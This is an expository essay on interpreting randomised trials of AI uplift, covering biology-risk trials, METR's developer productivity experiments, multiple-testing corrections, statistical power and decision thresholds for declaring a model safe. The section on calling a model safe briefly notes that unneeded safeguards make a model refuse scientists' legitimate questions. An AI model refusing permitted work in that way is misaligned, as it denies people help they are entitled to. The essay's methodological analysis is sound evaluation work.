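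Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at the cell culture task, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, because they considered each a distinct skill. That is defensible for a reader interested in cell culture in particular, but not for one scanning the results for any sign that AI helps. Dropping people who left early also weakens the comparison, because randomisation balanced only the groups that started the trial. The AI group as a whole also succeeded about six days sooner (p = 0.02), which gives some further support to the belief that AI helps novices with this task.

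Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, discussed it in a post for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Several forecasters lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the result. The trial also established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about, so a later trial that finds a gain of 15 points will be easier to interpret. But Righetti warns against treating such trials as the only test of safety. They measure a model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The trial might therefore underestimate what determined people could do. It also provides little evidence about newer systems, since four leading models came out while it was running.

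### A correction that changed the verdict

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, and specialists marked the answers out of 10 for accuracy without knowing who had used GPT-4. The average mark was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift".

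A p-value above the threshold cannot show that an effect is "at most" a certain size. That requires a confidence interval whose upper end is no larger than that size. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects.

The study compared the groups on five measures, including completeness and time taken, for each task and each level of expertise. That makes 50 comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.001. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if the company had tested only total accuracy, without a correction.

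The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction suits a search through many unrelated outcomes, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He pointed out that the group with GPT-4 did better in nine of ten accuracy comparisons and that each cell of the design had only 25 people. He thought the correction was unnecessary and had hidden a worrying result.

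Marcus is right to treat "GPT-4 improves accuracy" as a single claim, and the need for a correction depends on the claim, as the section on multiple tests explained. But he overstates the evidence that GPT-4 helps. He treats the lead of the experts with GPT-4 on all five tasks as five coin tosses, with a 1 in 32 chance of all favoring GPT-4, but the same 50 experts did every task, so the results are not independent. He also points to a fourfold difference on one task, where four of the 25 experts with the model reached a high mark, compared with one of the 25 without it. If the model made no difference, at least four of those five successes would fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Because nobody had committed in advance to testing total accuracy alone, readers cannot tell how the decision would have gone if the data had looked different. Marcus proposes a larger group of experts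 and one preregistered test, which would have settled the argument.

RAND's finding of no significant difference also turned into a stronger claim as people repeated it, although nobody had collected more data. About a week before the OpenAI study, the research organisation had compared attack plans that 15 small teams wrote with or without chatbots, and found no significant difference in their scores. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND's conclusion that the models "do not increase the risk" of an attack, and calls this a possible overstatement because the teams only wrote plans. A forum post about the OpenAI study then opened by saying that, according to RAND, language models have no effect on people's ability to make biological weapons.

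### Counting verdicts or reading sizes

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human trials of this kind up to mid-2026. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Seven of them are below.

| Trial | Participants | Estimated effect of AI | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | no clear gain | no (p = 0.64) |
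| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people | 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10 | not after correction |
| Anthropic, laboratory work, 2025 | 8 people | no evidence of a gain | no test reported |
| Laboratory pilot, 2025 | 10 people | in favour of AI | no test reported |
| Trial of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | not stated | 2.53 and 1.70 times | no test reported |
| Written biology tasks, 2026 | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate | yes |
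| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | 0.79 times on the main outcome, 1.42 times on a typical task | no |

Only one of the seven results is significant, but that doesn't show that AI rarely helps. Counting significant results gives a trial of eight people the same weight as one of 153. Suppose AI doubled the odds of success and ten teams each ran a trial with 36% power. In about 73% of such sets of ten, fewer than half of the trials would be significant, so going by the majority would wrongly suggest that AI didn't help.

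The estimates show, as the verdicts do not, that the large gain comes from work on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is compatible with the Active Site result, because written answers and physical work are different outcomes, and the interval for a typical laboratory task ends about where the interval for written tasks begins. Averaging the estimates would mean little, because the trials used different models and measured different things, and some came from companies testing their own products.

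*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports the pilot with ten people, goes further and argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for these studies. Its reason is that regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision, so a description of how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful than a verdict. This is good advice for a study of ten people, but it is less convincing for a company that has to decide whether to release a model.

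### Developers who were slower with AI

METR's best-known trial found a statistically significant slowdown when programmers were allowed to use AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

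The estimate comes from a regression:

log(time taken) = a + b × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(forecast time without AI)

The forecast corrects for each task's difficulty. The proportional change in time is e^b − 1. The published interval implies that b is about 0.175 with a standard error of about 0.079, so the estimate is 2.2 standard errors from zero and the p-value is about 0.03.

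After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. The same regression can test that belief by taking a 20% saving as the null hypothesis. A saving of that size corresponds to b = −0.223, which is five standard errors from the estimate, so the p-value is below one in a million. The data are therefore much stronger evidence against a 20% saving than against no effect. METR (2025) reports that its staff considered leading with the finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, which they thought was more robust than the slowdown. They kept the slowdown in the headline because they trusted the measurement and thought that playing it down would not represent the evidence fairly.

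The result licenses the belief that these 16 developers, on tasks they chose in projects they knew well, with tools from the first half of 2025, probably worked more slowly when they could use AI. The slowdown also appeared with other estimation methods, and for 75% of the developers. But this was one trial, with p near 0.03. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which this result would miss, and says that a single study is evidence about one particular combination of people, tasks and tools.

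Becker and colleagues warned against the much broader conclusion that AI slows programmers down. They noted that their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, but cautioned that they had too little data to test them separately. Such comparisons are fragile. The only developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience with the main AI tool was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice helps. A second developer later reported having misstated their experience and also having more than 50 hours. Including that person's tasks moved the estimate to roughly zero.

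### The follow-up experiment

The claim also did not hold for long. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results the following February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
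| Late 2025, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results is significant, but that does not show that the effect of AI went from harmful to nil. Testing for a change requires comparing the results with each other. On the logarithmic scale, the estimates for the original group and the returning developers differ by about 0.37, with a standard error of about 0.16 if the two experiments are treated as independent. That difference has a p-value of about 0.02, which is some evidence that something changed, even though the second estimate on its own is not significantly different from zero.

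The experiment cannot show how much of the change came from better tools. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true time saving is likely larger than its estimates, but it calls the data "very weak evidence" about the size of that saving.

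A confidence interval does not account for this problem. The interval for new recruits excludes a saving above 15%, and with complete data it could have worked like an equivalence test against large gains. Here it excludes them only for the tasks that people were willing to do without AI. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate the effect of the missing tasks. AI shortened the work by 6% over the whole sample, and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by an hour or more. Assuming that half of the possible data was missing and resembled the most favourable part of the rest, TFD estimated a saving of 20%. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large contrast, and calls the result a rough exercise, not a best guess. It does show that the missing tasks could matter more than the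 sampling error.

### Calling a model safe

A company that wrongly believes AI slows programmers down may put off buying a useful tool, but the next experiment can correct the mistake cheaply. When a trial tests whether AI gives people dangerous skills, a missed effect can do much more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm leads a developer to add safeguards that a harmless model did not need, which costs money and makes the model refuse legitimate questions from scientists. A missed effect may put a dangerous ability in many people's hands. OpenAI wrote of its own 2024 trial that common statistical methods guard mainly against false positives, while in tests of a model's risks "false negatives are potentially much more costly".

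The usual test puts the burden of proof in the wrong place for showing that a model does not give dangerous help. With "no uplift" as the null hypothesis, the easiest way for a developer to find no significant uplift is to run a small trial. Stricter thresholds make this worse. Moving from 0.05 to 0.005 would have cut the Active Site trial's power to detect a tripling of the odds from 73% to roughly 40%. A threshold of 0.005 is sensible for claiming that AI has an effect, but dangerous when a nonsignificant result will be used to claim that it has none. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, asks developers to state what their trial did and did not have the power to show. An equivalence test goes further by making "this model gives a dangerous amount of help" the null hypothesis, which a small trial will rarely reject.

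The decision can also directly weigh how bad each mistake would be, as in Rudner's argument about how much evidence is enough. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unguarded would be 19 times as bad as guarding a harmless one. Safeguards are then worth adding whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. Suppose also that a model is "dangerous" if it at least doubles novices' success on a typical laboratory task. If the uncertainty around the Active Site model's estimate of 1.42 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability of at least a doubling is about 13%. On those assumptions, the developer should add the safeguards, even though the main test gave p = 0.759. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the same data would favour leaving the safeguards out.

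Righetti advises building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since they take months to develop, and running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests companies use before each release. Between trials, a company would accept some risk that its model is more dangerous than the last trial suggested. That risk can be tolerable if the company runs the model on its own computers and can tighten its safeguards later, but not if anyone can download the model, because the developer cannot take it back.
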